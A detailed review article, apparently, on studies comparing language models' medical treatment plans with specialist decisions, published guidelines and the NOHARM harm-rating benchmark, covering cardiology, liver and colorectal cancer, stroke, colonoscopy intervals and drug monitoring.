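- GPT-3.5 gave opposite answers to the same question about a healthy 72-year-old woman. The team chose surgery, but the 2025 European guideline has lowered the age limit from 75 to 70, so a team today could well choose the catheter.

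### Bypass surgery, stents or medicines alone

In coronary artery disease, surgeons can bypass the narrowed arteries with grafts, or cardiologists can open them from inside, usually with stents. Some patients do better on medicines alone. Mola, Yıldırım and Gül (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT o1 and ChatGPT 4o the details of 128 patients whom a heart team in Ankara had assessed in 2024. Each model had to pick one of the three treatments. The published accuracy figures imply these totals:

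| Treatment | Heart team | ChatGPT o1 | ChatGPT 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| Stents | 16 | 29 | 71 |
| Medicines alone | 12 | 0 | 3 |

ChatGPT o1 chose the same treatment as the team for 89 patients (70%) and ChatGPT 4o for 54 (42%), with kappas of 0.17 and 0.03. Recommending bypass surgery for everyone would have matched the team in 78% of cases. ChatGPT o1 recommended bypass surgery for 99 patients, about as many as the team did, but the team had chosen another treatment for 17 of them. ChatGPT 4o recommended stents for 54 patients whom the team had sent for surgery.

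Many of those 54 mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives, especially since the team saw the angiogram images and the models had only a written description. It is more worrying that both models recommended a procedure for all 12 patients whom the team kept on medicines. One was a 64-year-old man with severe lung disease, leukemia, diabetes and a heart that pumped out only 25% of its blood with each beat (55% or more is typical). The team judged surgery too dangerous, but both models recommended a bypass. For an 85-year-old woman with a weak heart, ChatGPT o1 recommended stents and ChatGPT 4o recommended a bypass.

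The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The third option was that medical therapy alone "is sufficient". For the man with leukemia, medicines were probably insufficient but less dangerous than an operation, and no option fitted that judgment.

ChatGPT 4o also made the opposite error. It chose medicines for a 68-year-old woman with a 90% narrowing near the start of the main artery at the front of the heart, on the grounds that only one vessel was diseased and her heart still pumped adequately. Mola and colleagues found no support for this reasoning in guidelines or ordinary practice.

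### Liver cancer treatment in Korea

*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 the researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 the registry data and the guidelines from the time of each diagnosis, and asked for the single best treatment for each patient. They attached the data as a spreadsheet and asked for a new column, so the models may have applied a few general rules to all the rows instead of considering each patient.

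Gemini 2.0 recommended the treatment the patient had received in 32.7% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 31.1% and Claude 3.5 in 26.8%. Two hepatologists judged the matches by type of treatment and ignored differences in dose.

Some mismatches were mild. ChatGPT 4o recommended surgery for 839 early-stage patients (29% of its early-stage mismatches) who had received ablation, in which a doctor destroys the tumor with heat through a needle. Either treatment can cure a small tumor. The model also recommended surgery for 107 early-stage patients who had received only supportive care. Surgery may have been contraindicated for some of them because their livers were too weak, and others may have refused it, but the registry doesn't record the reasons.

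In early disease, the models recommended surgery or ablation for many patients whose doctors had used chemoembolization, which delivers chemotherapy into the artery feeding the tumor and then blocks it. In advanced disease, the models usually recommended supportive care or drugs such as sorafenib, where doctors had often used chemoembolization. Across all stages, the most common mismatch was that the models recommended chemoembolization for patients whose doctors had chosen surgery.

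#### Agreement and survival

Yang and colleagues then compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation and those whose treatment did not. The table shows hazard ratios adjusted for recorded differences between patients. A ratio of 0.74 means that, at any given time, matched patients died at 74% of the rate of the others.

| Stage | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
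|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B (intermediate) | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| C (advanced) | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |

The difference between early and late disease comes mostly from which patients ended up in the matched group. No patient was treated on a model's advice, so the difference does not show that the advice was good in early disease and deadly in late disease.

Suppose a model recommended surgery for every early-stage patient. Its recommendations would match the doctors' decisions only for patients the doctors had considered fit for surgery, and those patients would tend to outlive the rest even if the recommendations reflected no medical knowledge. The registry data fit this explanation. Early-stage patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's choice were on average three years younger than the others and had higher albumin levels and platelet counts, both signs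 of a healthier liver.

In advanced disease, by contrast, doctors used chemoembolization or even surgery in patients whose livers still worked well, and gave sicker patients the drugs and supportive care that the models recommended. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of the patients whose treatment matched the models' recommendations and 24% of the others. The matched patients also had more bilirubin in their blood, a sign of a failing liver.

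The researchers weighted the patients to try to remove these differences between the groups. The hazard ratios for ChatGPT 4o became 0.85 in early disease and 1.51 in advanced disease, so the pattern weakened but remained. Weighting could not account for the tumor's exact position, whether a surgeon could remove it, or what the patient wanted, because the registry did not record them. When the researchers compared patients who had received the same treatment, those for whom the model had recommended it did not consistently live longer. The study also cannot show that the doctors were right to depart from the guidelines in advanced disease, because they did so for fitter patients.

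The low agreement rates also depend on what counts as the specialists' decision. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, a study of 100 patients published in July 2026, found substantial agreement between models' recommendations and those of a hospital's tumor board. A board's recommendation is closer to a guideline than the final treatment is, because treatment also depends on refusals, complications and what the hospital can offer.

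### Colorectal cancer plans read blind

Asking specialists to rate both sets of plans without knowing who wrote them avoids treating every difference as an error. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*. They tested GatorOnco, a small model they had trained on clinical text from the University of Florida's hospitals, which looks up US cancer guidelines as it writes. For 79 patients, five oncologists gave scores from 1 to 5 to GatorOnco's plan, the oncologists' own plan and a plan from Llama 3.1 8B, the general model from which GatorOnco was built.

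GatorOnco and the oncologists scored almost the same for correctness (4.09 and 4.11) and identically for safety (4.22). Llama scored only 2.72 for safety, although its plans were about as readable as the oncologists'. GatorOnco's plans were more complete than the oncologists' (3.91 against 3.52). In a separate test, GatorOnco named exactly the set of treatment types that the oncologists considered suitable in 73 of the 79 cases (92%). The other models did so in 55 to 68 cases. Lyu and colleagues do not report a consistent bias towards one treatment.

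The comparison favors GatorOnco in some ways. All five raters are co-authors from the same institution, and two of them had helped prepare the cases, so they may have recognized some of the plans. Average scores can also be high even if a few of the plans are dangerous.

GatorOnco's training also rewarded agreement with those same hospitals' oncologists. A plan with the wrong type of treatment earned nothing. Otherwise the reward was:

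reward = 1 + 0.5 × (2 × drugs in common) / (drugs in the model's plan + drugs in the oncologists' plan)

A correct three-drug regimen scored 1.5. Adding a fourth, contraindicated drug would have lowered the score only slightly, to about 1.43, because the formula has no separate penalty for harm. Agreement with specialists is therefore a weak measure of contraindicated recommendations and a weak training signal for avoiding them.

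### Contraindicated procedures

Thrombolysis can save brain tissue by dissolving the clot that caused a stroke, but it can be fatal in a patient who is bleeding or at high risk of bleeding. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, compared models' recommendations with the treatment recorded for stroke patients at two Chinese hospitals and in published case reports. The options were thrombolysis, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, or a finding that the patient had not had a stroke caused by a clot.

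On their own, the models chose correctly in 46% (GPT-OSS-20B) to 72% (GPT-OSS-120B) of cases. Slightly more than half the patients had received standard medical treatment, so always recommending it would have been more accurate than the weakest model. A system that summarized the case, worked through a short series of guideline steps and then chose from a fixed list raised accuracy to between 54% and 83%.

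These accuracy figures count withholding thrombolysis from someone who needed it the same as giving it to someone with a brain hemorrhage. *Large language models for neurology*, a review, describes an earlier test with the same problem. A model with extra training on stroke cases screened patients for thrombolysis with 89.4% accuracy, but its safety depends on how often it wrongly cleared patients for treatment.

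Spinal anesthesia in patients taking anticoagulants is a better-studied example. In the surgical cases of Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, 104 of the 110 lowest ratings for GPT-5.4's choice of anesthetic were for spinal anesthesia. Case complexity doesn't explain the low ratings. In 51 straightforward cases, all four models recommended going ahead with surgery. GPT-5.4's choice of anesthetic got the lowest possible score in 68 of the 102 ratings of these cases, while the choices of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 never did.

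Claude made its worst anesthetic choices in eight other cases, seven of which involved spinal anesthesia. It also recommended going ahead with surgery in all 100 cases, although the raters sometimes thought it should have recommended waiting. The scoring sheet had no category for contraindicated procedures, so some of the low scores may reflect a strong preference for general anesthesia rather than a contraindication.

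A model's answers can also vary between users. In a study by Willson and colleagues, three reviewers used different devices to ask the models the same questions about anticoagulants and nerve-block injections. The proportions of correct, too short, too long and missing intervals differed significantly between reviewers for Gemini 3.1 but not for ChatGPT 5.3. A clinician who gets a safe interval from Gemini once therefore has little assurance that a colleague will get the same one.

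### Specialist decisions as a standard

All these comparisons are open to the objection that specialists are often wrong, or at least disagree, and the evidence partly supports it. In a further experiment by Yan and colleagues, 12 doctors with varied experience working without a model matched a multidisciplinary team's stroke decision in only 73.1% of cases. Junior doctors from other specialties matched it in 60%. A model that matches recorded decisions 72% of the time may therefore be no worse than many doctors, although the cases were different. With advice from DeepSeek-R1, the doctors' agreement with the team rose to 88.6%.

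Specialists also depart from guidelines. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of patients with colorectal cancer start on treatment that does not follow guidelines. In their own study, the oncologists' plans averaged only 4.11 for correctness, even though the researchers had asked oncologists to complete unfinished plans and fix clear errors beforehand.

In the valve study, Hoffmann and colleagues reviewed the heart team's decisions and found no substantial departures from the guideline. Yet the recommendations of a simple flowchart built from the same guideline matched those decisions only about as well as the best models' did, with a kappa of roughly 0.6. The guideline evidently leaves room for judgment, so no model could be expected to match every decision a particular team made.

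Even if the objection is valid, it was an error to invent the 56-year-old man's frailty and to recommend a heart transplant for a patient who needs a new valve. The objection also doesn't easily explain why both ChatGPT models recommended a procedure for all 12 patients whom the Ankara team treated with medicines. The team may have been too cautious with some of them, but probably not with all.

An imperfect standard can also make a model look better than it is. If a model repeats a specialist's mistake, or recommends the specialist's treatment although later evidence favors another, the study counts it as a success. In the Korean registry, recommending sorafenib for advanced cancer counted as a match if the patient had received it, but newer drug combinations have since replaced it as the usual first choice.

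## Tests against published guidelines: thresholds and monitoring intervals

Using a published guideline as the answer key lets researchers check the targets, cut-offs and dates that clinician panels seldom scored. If the guideline sets a target INR of 3.0 and a model writes 2.5, researchers can mark the number wrong without a panel vote. The result still depends on which country's guideline and which edition they choose.

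### European cardiology guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, wrote 160 questions on four European guidelines. Half were on the 2025 valve guideline, and the rest covered atrial fibrillation (2024), heart muscle disease (2023) and prevention (2021). One hundred questions asked for advice for a patient from a published case report, and the other 60 asked for facts such as thresholds. An experienced internist approved every question.

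Each question then went through five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences. The prompt told it to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into single claims.
3. A search program found the five guideline passages closest to each general claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it open.
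5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the checking started again, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tried four search settings and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. They read all 606 claims that the checker had refuted in the first round. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. The checker was wrong about another 235, which agreed with the guideline. The rest followed another source (50) or another edition of the guideline (37). The researchers did not count claims from other editions as errors, although a clinician would object to any that were out of date.

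Many of the 284 were repeats. The internist confirmed 59 distinct errors across 39 of the 160 questions, so GPT-5.4 made at least one confirmed error on about a quarter of them in three attempts.

| Type of error | Distinct errors, of 59 |
|---|---|
| Wrong number for a threshold, dose or boundary | 25 (42%) |
| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 14 (24%) |
| Wrong formal class or level of evidence | 8 (14%) |
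| Right statement applied to the wrong group of patients | 6 (10%) |
| Guideline section cited for something it does not contain | 6 (10%) |

In European guidelines, the verb shows how strong a recommendation is. "Is recommended" means that doctors should normally do it, while "should be considered" leaves them more room to decide. A model that swaps the two can present an optional step as a required one.

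After the corrections, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained a real error that the checker had flagged. This excludes errors the checker accepted. To estimate those, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. Weighted to represent all 14,274 accepted claims, the error rate was 3.2%, or about 450 wrong claims. That is roughly one unnoticed error for every four answers, but because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from one per 20 answers to one per two.

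All five of these errors altered guideline content rather than inventing it. Two answers put the threshold for an episode of rapid rhythm in the heart's upper chambers at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. One gave a systolic blood pressure target that excluded 130 mmHg, which the guideline includes. Another turned "should be considered" into a full recommendation. The last added gene variants to the criteria for patients who can exercise at low risk. The exercise error seems the most dangerous, because exertion can trigger fatal heart rhythms in some inherited diseases of the heart muscle.

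#### Comparing numbers and verbs

Masimov and colleagues propose another check for such errors, in which a program would compare the numbers and recommendation verbs in each claim with those in the retrieved passage. They have not built it, but they estimate that it would have caught four of the five errors. It would presumably have missed the exercise error, which has no wrong number or verb.

Even with numbers, the check could miss errors. To catch the blood pressure error, it would have to compare the boundaries of the two ranges, since 130 appears in both. If a passage lists INR targets for aortic and mitral valves, the check could also accept an aortic target in the plan of a patient with a mitral valve, because that number appears in the source.

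A poor checker can also introduce errors. Of the 49 real errors that remained flagged in the final answers, 17 (35%) came from the correction step. When the checker marked a correct threshold as wrong, GPT-5.4 was told to fix it and sometimes replaced it with a wrong number.

Repeating the process helped more than any change to the search. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Checking the accepted claims again with GPT-5.4 also helped: 3 of the 11 claims it rejected were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 it accepted. A hospital could therefore send the rejected claims to a doctor first. All these figures depend on the judgment of one internist, and both models come from OpenAI, so they may miss the same errors.

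### Neurology and heart valve questions

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, compared models with and without retrieval on 13 guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. They wrote 65 factual questions and 65 short cases, and asked each one four times in 2024. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed very closely (kappa 0.92).

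| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with the guidelines | 87% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 67% | 22% | 11% |

GPT-4o was the best of the seven models that answered from memory, and the worst, Mixtral, was correct only 25% of the time. The document system had an advantage because its collection held exactly the guidelines in the test, while a hospital's collection would be larger and less well organized.

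The neurologists describe seven recurring kinds of error but do not count how often each occurs. In one kind, "missing clear cutoffs", a model invents or confuses a number. In their example, a model gave the minimum body temperature for a brain death examination as 32°C instead of 36°C. Another kind is outdated or conflicting information, such as an answer that relied on a brain death protocol from 2010.

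Retrieval helped less on patient cases than on factual questions. GPT-4o with the guidelines was correct on 92% of the factual questions and 82% of the cases. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that a case shares fewer words with the guideline, so the search is more likely to return the wrong passage. A similar gap appears in rheumatology, where *ChatGPT and other large language models inflammatory arthritis systematic review* reports average accuracy of 4.2 out of 6 on cases and 5.3 on direct questions. Treatment plans are always about a patient, so results from factual questions probably overstate how accurate the models' plans would be.

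Newer models do well when they only have to recognize the right answer. Mirzaoğlu, Ulutaş and Karaca (2026), in *ChatGPT response consistency to the 2025 ESC/EACTS guidelines*, gave ChatGPT-5.2 the same 100 questions on the valve guideline twice, 14 days apart. It got 88 right the first time and 93 the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its score was 96.7% both times on the 60 true-or-false questions and rose from 75% to 87.5% on the 40 multiple-choice questions.

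ChatGPT-5.2 missed two true-or-false questions both times, but some of its answers changed. The moderate kappa is consistent with it missing one question both times and a different second question each time. Agreement on the multiple-choice questions was low. Writing a plan is harder than this test because the model has to produce the correct number without a list of options.

### Colonoscopy after polyp removal

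After removing polyps from the bowel, doctors must decide when to repeat the colonoscopy. A cancer may grow if they wait too long, but repeating it too soon puts the patient through another bowel preparation and a small risk of perforation for little benefit. Guidelines set the interval by the number, size and type of the polyps, so researchers can score a model's answer as right, too soon or too late.

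Amini, Chang and colleagues (*Comparing ChatGPT3.5 and Bard recommendations for colonoscopy intervals*, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard the reports of 549 patients at two Los Angeles hospitals. The prompt named the 2020 US guideline but did not include its text. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 505 patients, according to gutsandgrowth's summary (*ChatGPT4 outperforms GI docs for postcolonoscopy surveillance advice*, 2024). Acharya, Mehta and colleagues (*Use of Large Language Models to Determine the Surveillance Colonoscopy Interval*) wrote the guideline's rules into the prompt and ran GPT-4o on 1,000 cases.

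In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to extract the details of each polyp from the reports. The model, Phi-4, is small and runs on a hospital's own computers. An ordinary program then applied the British rules to those details to choose the surveillance interval. The researchers compared the results with routine booking at a London hospital, judging both against a gastroenterologist's review of the full records.

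| Method and guideline | Patients | Right | Too soon or unnecessary | Too late or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, US | 549 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5, US | 549 | 60.4% | 28.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4, US | 505 | 85.7% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o with the rules in the prompt, US | 1,000 | 94.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Phi-4 with fixed rules, UK | 95 | 92.6% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Routine booking, UK | 95 | 78.9% | 7.4% | 13.7% |

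The older models usually erred by recommending follow-up too soon. Routine booking in London made the more dangerous error of late or missing follow-up, and 7 of the 13 patients affected had no colonoscopy booked. In the GPT-4 study, doctors matched the expert panel less often than the model did (75.4% against 85.7%). For this narrow task, a model's errors may be less of a problem than the errors hospitals already make.

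GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.8% with one to three polyps to 88.2% with four or more. Putting the rules in the prompt does not help if the model miscounts the polyps or overlooks the largest one. If fixed rules outside the model set the interval, a reviewer can see whether a wrong interval came from a misread report or a wrong rule, and staff can update the rules for a new guideline edition without changing the model.

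Fixed rules cannot account for facts they leave out. The London audit began with 127 patients, but Zecevic and colleagues excluded from the comparison 32 who needed a different kind of follow-up, for example because they had bowel cancer or inflammatory bowel disease. In daily use, the tool would give some of these patients a standard interval, which would be protocol-like advice.

### Blood tests for lithium, methotrexate and amiodarone

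Lithium for bipolar disorder, methotrexate for arthritis and amiodarone for abnormal heart rhythms can all damage organs before the patient feels ill, so doctors order regular blood tests. No published study appears to have measured how often models give the right testing interval for any of these drugs. *Assessing the accuracy and completeness of artificial intelligence language models* (2024) comes closest. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered all 23 general questions about methotrexate correctly, and Bard and Bing answered 74% correctly. The questions came from an earlier study of common concerns about the drug, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model would schedule the next liver test on time.

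Published guidance differs on how often to test patients taking lithium, so a test of model-drafted plans would first have to choose which schedule to grade against. Right Decisions' *Routine monitoring (Lithium)*, a Scottish health service page, requires a lithium level every three months and thyroid and kidney tests every six. *Lithium Monitoring in Adult Community Mental Health Patients* (AlDhaheri, AlAzeezi and colleagues, 2025) cites English guidance that sets all of these at six months, with more frequent tests for older patients and those taking interacting drugs. *Facts and myths about the use of lithium for bipolar disorder*, by an international group of experts, recommends tests every one to two months for half a year and then every six to twelve months. After the first six months, a plan that scheduled the next lithium level 12 months away would meet the expert group's recommendation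 but be nine months late under the Scottish schedule.

Monitoring intervals would be easier to grade for methotrexate than for amiodarone. Most methotrexate recommendations call for tests every two to four weeks at first and every three months after half a year, according to MDedge's *Could risk stratifying methotrexate users lead less frequent testing*. *Amiodarone Therapy* reports few guidelines for amiodarone, with routine tests either yearly or every six months, so a grader with a single answer key would mark some acceptable amiodarone plans wrong.

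### Why models misstate numbers

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for wrong numbers. The evidence is strongest for old guideline editions and weakest for figures borrowed from a more common condition.

#### Superseded editions

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested whether models repeat outdated advice, using 512 medical questions whose answers had changed with new evidence. All eight models gave some outdated answers, and the researchers traced the outdated knowledge to the training text. The results show that models repeat old medical conclusions, but because the questions came from systematic reviews rather than guidelines, they don't measure how often this leads to a wrong target range.

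In the neurology study, GPT-4o tended to do worse on newer guidelines when it answered from memory. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, wrote 630 scenarios about recently updated advice in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Web search improved the adherence of Google's Gemini models to the new advice by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points on general scenarios. A Gemini model graded the answers.

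The Los Angeles colonoscopy results may also reflect an old edition of a guideline. GPT-3.5 recommended an interval of 5 to 10 years for 91 patients, while the expert panel chose it for only four. The 2012 US guideline gave that interval for one or two small adenomas, the most common kind of precancerous polyp. The 2020 edition changed the interval for these adenomas to 7 to 10 years but kept 5 to 10 years for one or two small sessile serrated lesions, another type of polyp. GPT-3.5 may have reproduced the old edition or used the wrong row of the new one, and the published counts are not enough to tell which. Bustamante-Balén (2025), in *Between hype and hard evidence*, suggests that earlier training can override the guideline named in a prompt, but this is a conjecture about the same study.

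#### Conflicting national guidelines

National guidelines differ on colonoscopy intervals as well as on INR and glucose targets. Under the rules that *Post-polypectomy surveillance interval and advanced neoplasia detection rates* summarizes, US and European doctors would repeat the colonoscopy after three years for a patient with a single ordinary 12 mm polyp, while British doctors would return the patient to routine screening. Sometimes the inputs used to assess risk also differ. For osteoporosis, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) contrasts a US risk tool with about 10 variables and a German-language one with more than 50.

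Researchers have partly tested whether models mix up these guidelines. *Comparing Large Language Models Accuracy in Following Interval Surveillance Colonoscopy Guidelines* (2024), a small comparison of colonoscopy advice, found that ChatGPT 4 sometimes cited British and European guidelines as well as the US one. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 scenarios in which US and international advice differ. The Gemini models followed the international advice less well than the US advice, and web search narrowed the gap by 4.2 points. This would fit the models falling back on American numbers, but a low score alone does not prove that the wrong number came from the American guideline.

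#### Figures from a more common condition

A model may give the wrong INR range for a patient with a mechanical mitral valve because it uses the usual range for atrial fibrillation. This explanation is plausible, and Masimov and colleagues similarly suggest that models shift to the value for a related group of patients. Six of the 59 errors they reported applied a correct statement to the wrong group, but this does not show why the models made those errors.

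A simple, direct test would be to ask a model for the same target in a common and a rare condition, and count how often its wrong answers for the rare condition match the target for the common one. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

#### Units and calculations

Laboratories report glucose in mg/dL in the United States and in mmol/L in Britain, and 10 mmol/L is 180 mg/dL. A model that copies a number from one unit to the other without converting it is wrong by a factor of 18. A nurse would probably notice a glucose target of "6 to 10 mg/dL", which is life-threateningly low. Unit errors inside a calculation are harder to notice because the plan may show only the result.

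*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that treats a creatinine of 134 μmol/L as 134 mg/dL, when the correct value is about 1.5 mg/dL. Doctors use creatinine, a waste product, to estimate kidney function. With this error, a formula that divides by creatinine would give an estimate 88 times too low, and a drug dose adjusted to it could be far too small.

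Their study used 940 cases that each require a calculation, such as kidney function or a risk score. GPT-4o passed 62.7% of the cases under the usual scoring, which accepts any final answer within 5% of the right one. The researchers then used a model to check the formula, the values taken from the record, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, with a tighter tolerance. Only 43.6% of GPT-4o's answers passed every step. Some of the rest had an acceptable final number despite a mistake in an earlier step, and the same mistake may produce a wrong answer for another patient.

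To reduce errors, the researchers also had a search program supply the formula and the model write code to do the arithmetic. Code prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help when the model misreads the record. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 44% to 64% on equations, but only from 43% to 51% on scores that add up points for clinical findings. On those scores, a single worked example in the prompt did better, at 62%.

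These experiments show that unit errors occur in calculations, but nobody has tested whether confusion over units explains the wrong target ranges in treatment plans.

### How retrieval fixes an error or introduces one

The minimum temperature for brain death testing shows both effects. Cold suppresses the reflexes that doctors test in a brain death examination, so the patient must first be warm enough. The current US minimum is 36°C, but US guidance from 1995 set it at 32°C, the number the model gave in the neurology study.

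A model that would otherwise answer 32°C can give the correct 36°C if it first searches a hospital's documents and finds the current guideline. But if the search returns an old hospital policy that still quotes 32°C, a model that would have answered correctly may switch to the wrong number and cite a real document for it. In the worst case, doctors could declare a patient dead whose reflexes would have returned with warming. Masanneck and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure, in which a system repeated an outdated dosage threshold from a document it had retrieved.

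A model that finds the new edition may still not use all of it. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between guideline editions, including changes to thresholds, doses and monitoring. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text from the new edition. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 92% of cases, but it included every important part of the change in only 78%. Common faults were a missing condition, the wrong strength of recommendation and advice for the wrong group of patients.

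An incomplete answer could still be safe. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. The researchers had chosen a sample with more difficult answers than usual. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new text reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed how many were complete. The prompts always included the old recommendation, which probably made the task harder. A hospital could create the same problem by leaving both editions in its document collection.

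When Bergamaschi and colleagues put BMJ Best Practice advice directly into the prompt, Gemini models did better with condensed excerpts than with the full articles. On recently updated and international advice, supplying the right text helped much more than web search did. The largest gains therefore came when the researchers had already picked the right guideline, but a tool in a clinic would have to find it without that help.

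## A benchmark that rates the harm of each recommended action

Tests that compare plans with guidelines count a wrong number as an error whether or not it would hurt anyone. The NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark instead uses physicians' ratings of how much harm would result from including or leaving out each possible action in a plan. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025 and published a revised version with newer models and a randomized study of physicians in July 2026.

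### From real consultations to rated actions

At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist answers from the medical record without seeing the patient. Wu and colleagues began with 16,399 of these electronic consultations. They kept 4,356 recent ones that a specialist had answered, and three physicians picked 149 candidates from ten specialties. The physicians altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values so nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case, and a single objection excluded it. In 61% of cases, the team added missing facts or made small changes to the recommended care. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty, plus 1,000 variants in which some details change but the right advice stays the same.

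To list the possible actions, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case. Merging duplicates reduced 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Each action is a specific order, such as a test, a referral, or a drug with its dose and duration. For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. The inappropriate ones include opioids for the pain and a trip to the emergency department.

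Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action without seeing each other's ratings. Their 9-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which is used to judge whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, with the WHO scale for how serious the harm would be. Each rating reflects the harm of leaving out an appropriate action or of doing an inappropriate one.

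| Rating | If the plan includes the action | If the plan leaves it out | Weight of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | correct | severe omission | 24 |
| 8 | correct | moderate omission | 8 |
| 7 | correct | mild omission | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | uncertain | no error | none for harm |
| 3 | mild commission | correct | 1 |
| 2 | moderate commission | correct | 8 |
| 1 | severe commission | correct | 24 |

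An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the severe grade. If they rated an action 9, 9 and 8, leaving it out is a moderate error. The benchmark therefore reports fewer severe errors than it would under a majority vote. The three ratings were within two points for 95.5% of the actions that the physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate. That figure excludes the uncertain actions, where disagreement is most likely.

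The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are a choice, since nobody can say that a severe error is exactly three times as bad as a moderate one. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and picked low weights from a region where small changes barely altered the models' ranking.

### Scoring a small plan by hand

Models answer in free text. ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, reports in its public repository, *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, that several language models then grade the answers against the specialists' rubric. If two antibiotics are equally good, the plan needs only one of them. If the plan picks an acceptable drug that is not the best one, the penalty is the difference between the two drugs' harm levels.

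Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate, so errors of commission lower it. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, so omissions lower it. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Wu and colleagues define these measures in words. With each action weighted by the harm of getting it wrong, they can be written as:

precision = weight of appropriate actions in the plan / (weight of appropriate actions in the plan + weight of inappropriate actions in the plan)

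recall = weight of appropriate actions in the plan / weight of all appropriate actions on the list

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The following case and ratings are invented. A woman with a mechanical mitral valve takes warfarin at home and has just started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. Her doctor asks a specialist how to manage the warfarin.

| Action on the list | Rating | Weight | In the model's plan? |
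|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the INR within a week | 9 | 24 | yes |
| Continue warfarin, target INR 2.5 to 3.5 | 9 | 24 | yes |
| Change to an antibiotic that interacts less | 8 | 8 | no |
| Explain which signs of bleeding need urgent care | 8 | 8 | no |
| Inform the anticoagulation clinic | 7 | 1 | yes |
| Order a CT scan of the head | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Give ibuprofen for the pain | 1 | 24 | no |

The appropriate actions in the plan weigh 24 + 24 + 1 = 49, and the unnecessary scan weighs 1, so precision is 49/50 = 0.98. All the appropriate actions, including those the plan omits, weigh 65, so recall is 49/65 = 0.75. F1 is 0.85, and the plan contains no severe error.

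If the model had also recommended ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin, F1 would fall to 0.71. If it had instead left out the INR recheck, F1 would fall further, to 0.55. Both errors are severe and have the same weight, but under these formulas a severe omission always lowers F1 more than a severe commission, because the plan also loses the credit it would have earned for the omitted action. NOHARM's best-known figure, the share of cases with at least one severe error, counts both kinds of error equally.

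### Results, and the comparison with doing nothing

The main analysis covers 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across all models. The medical publisher AMBOSS reports in its own announcement, *Independent benchmark* (2026), that its search assistant LiSA had the lowest rate. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, give 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the best general model, and name Llama 4 Maverick as the worst.

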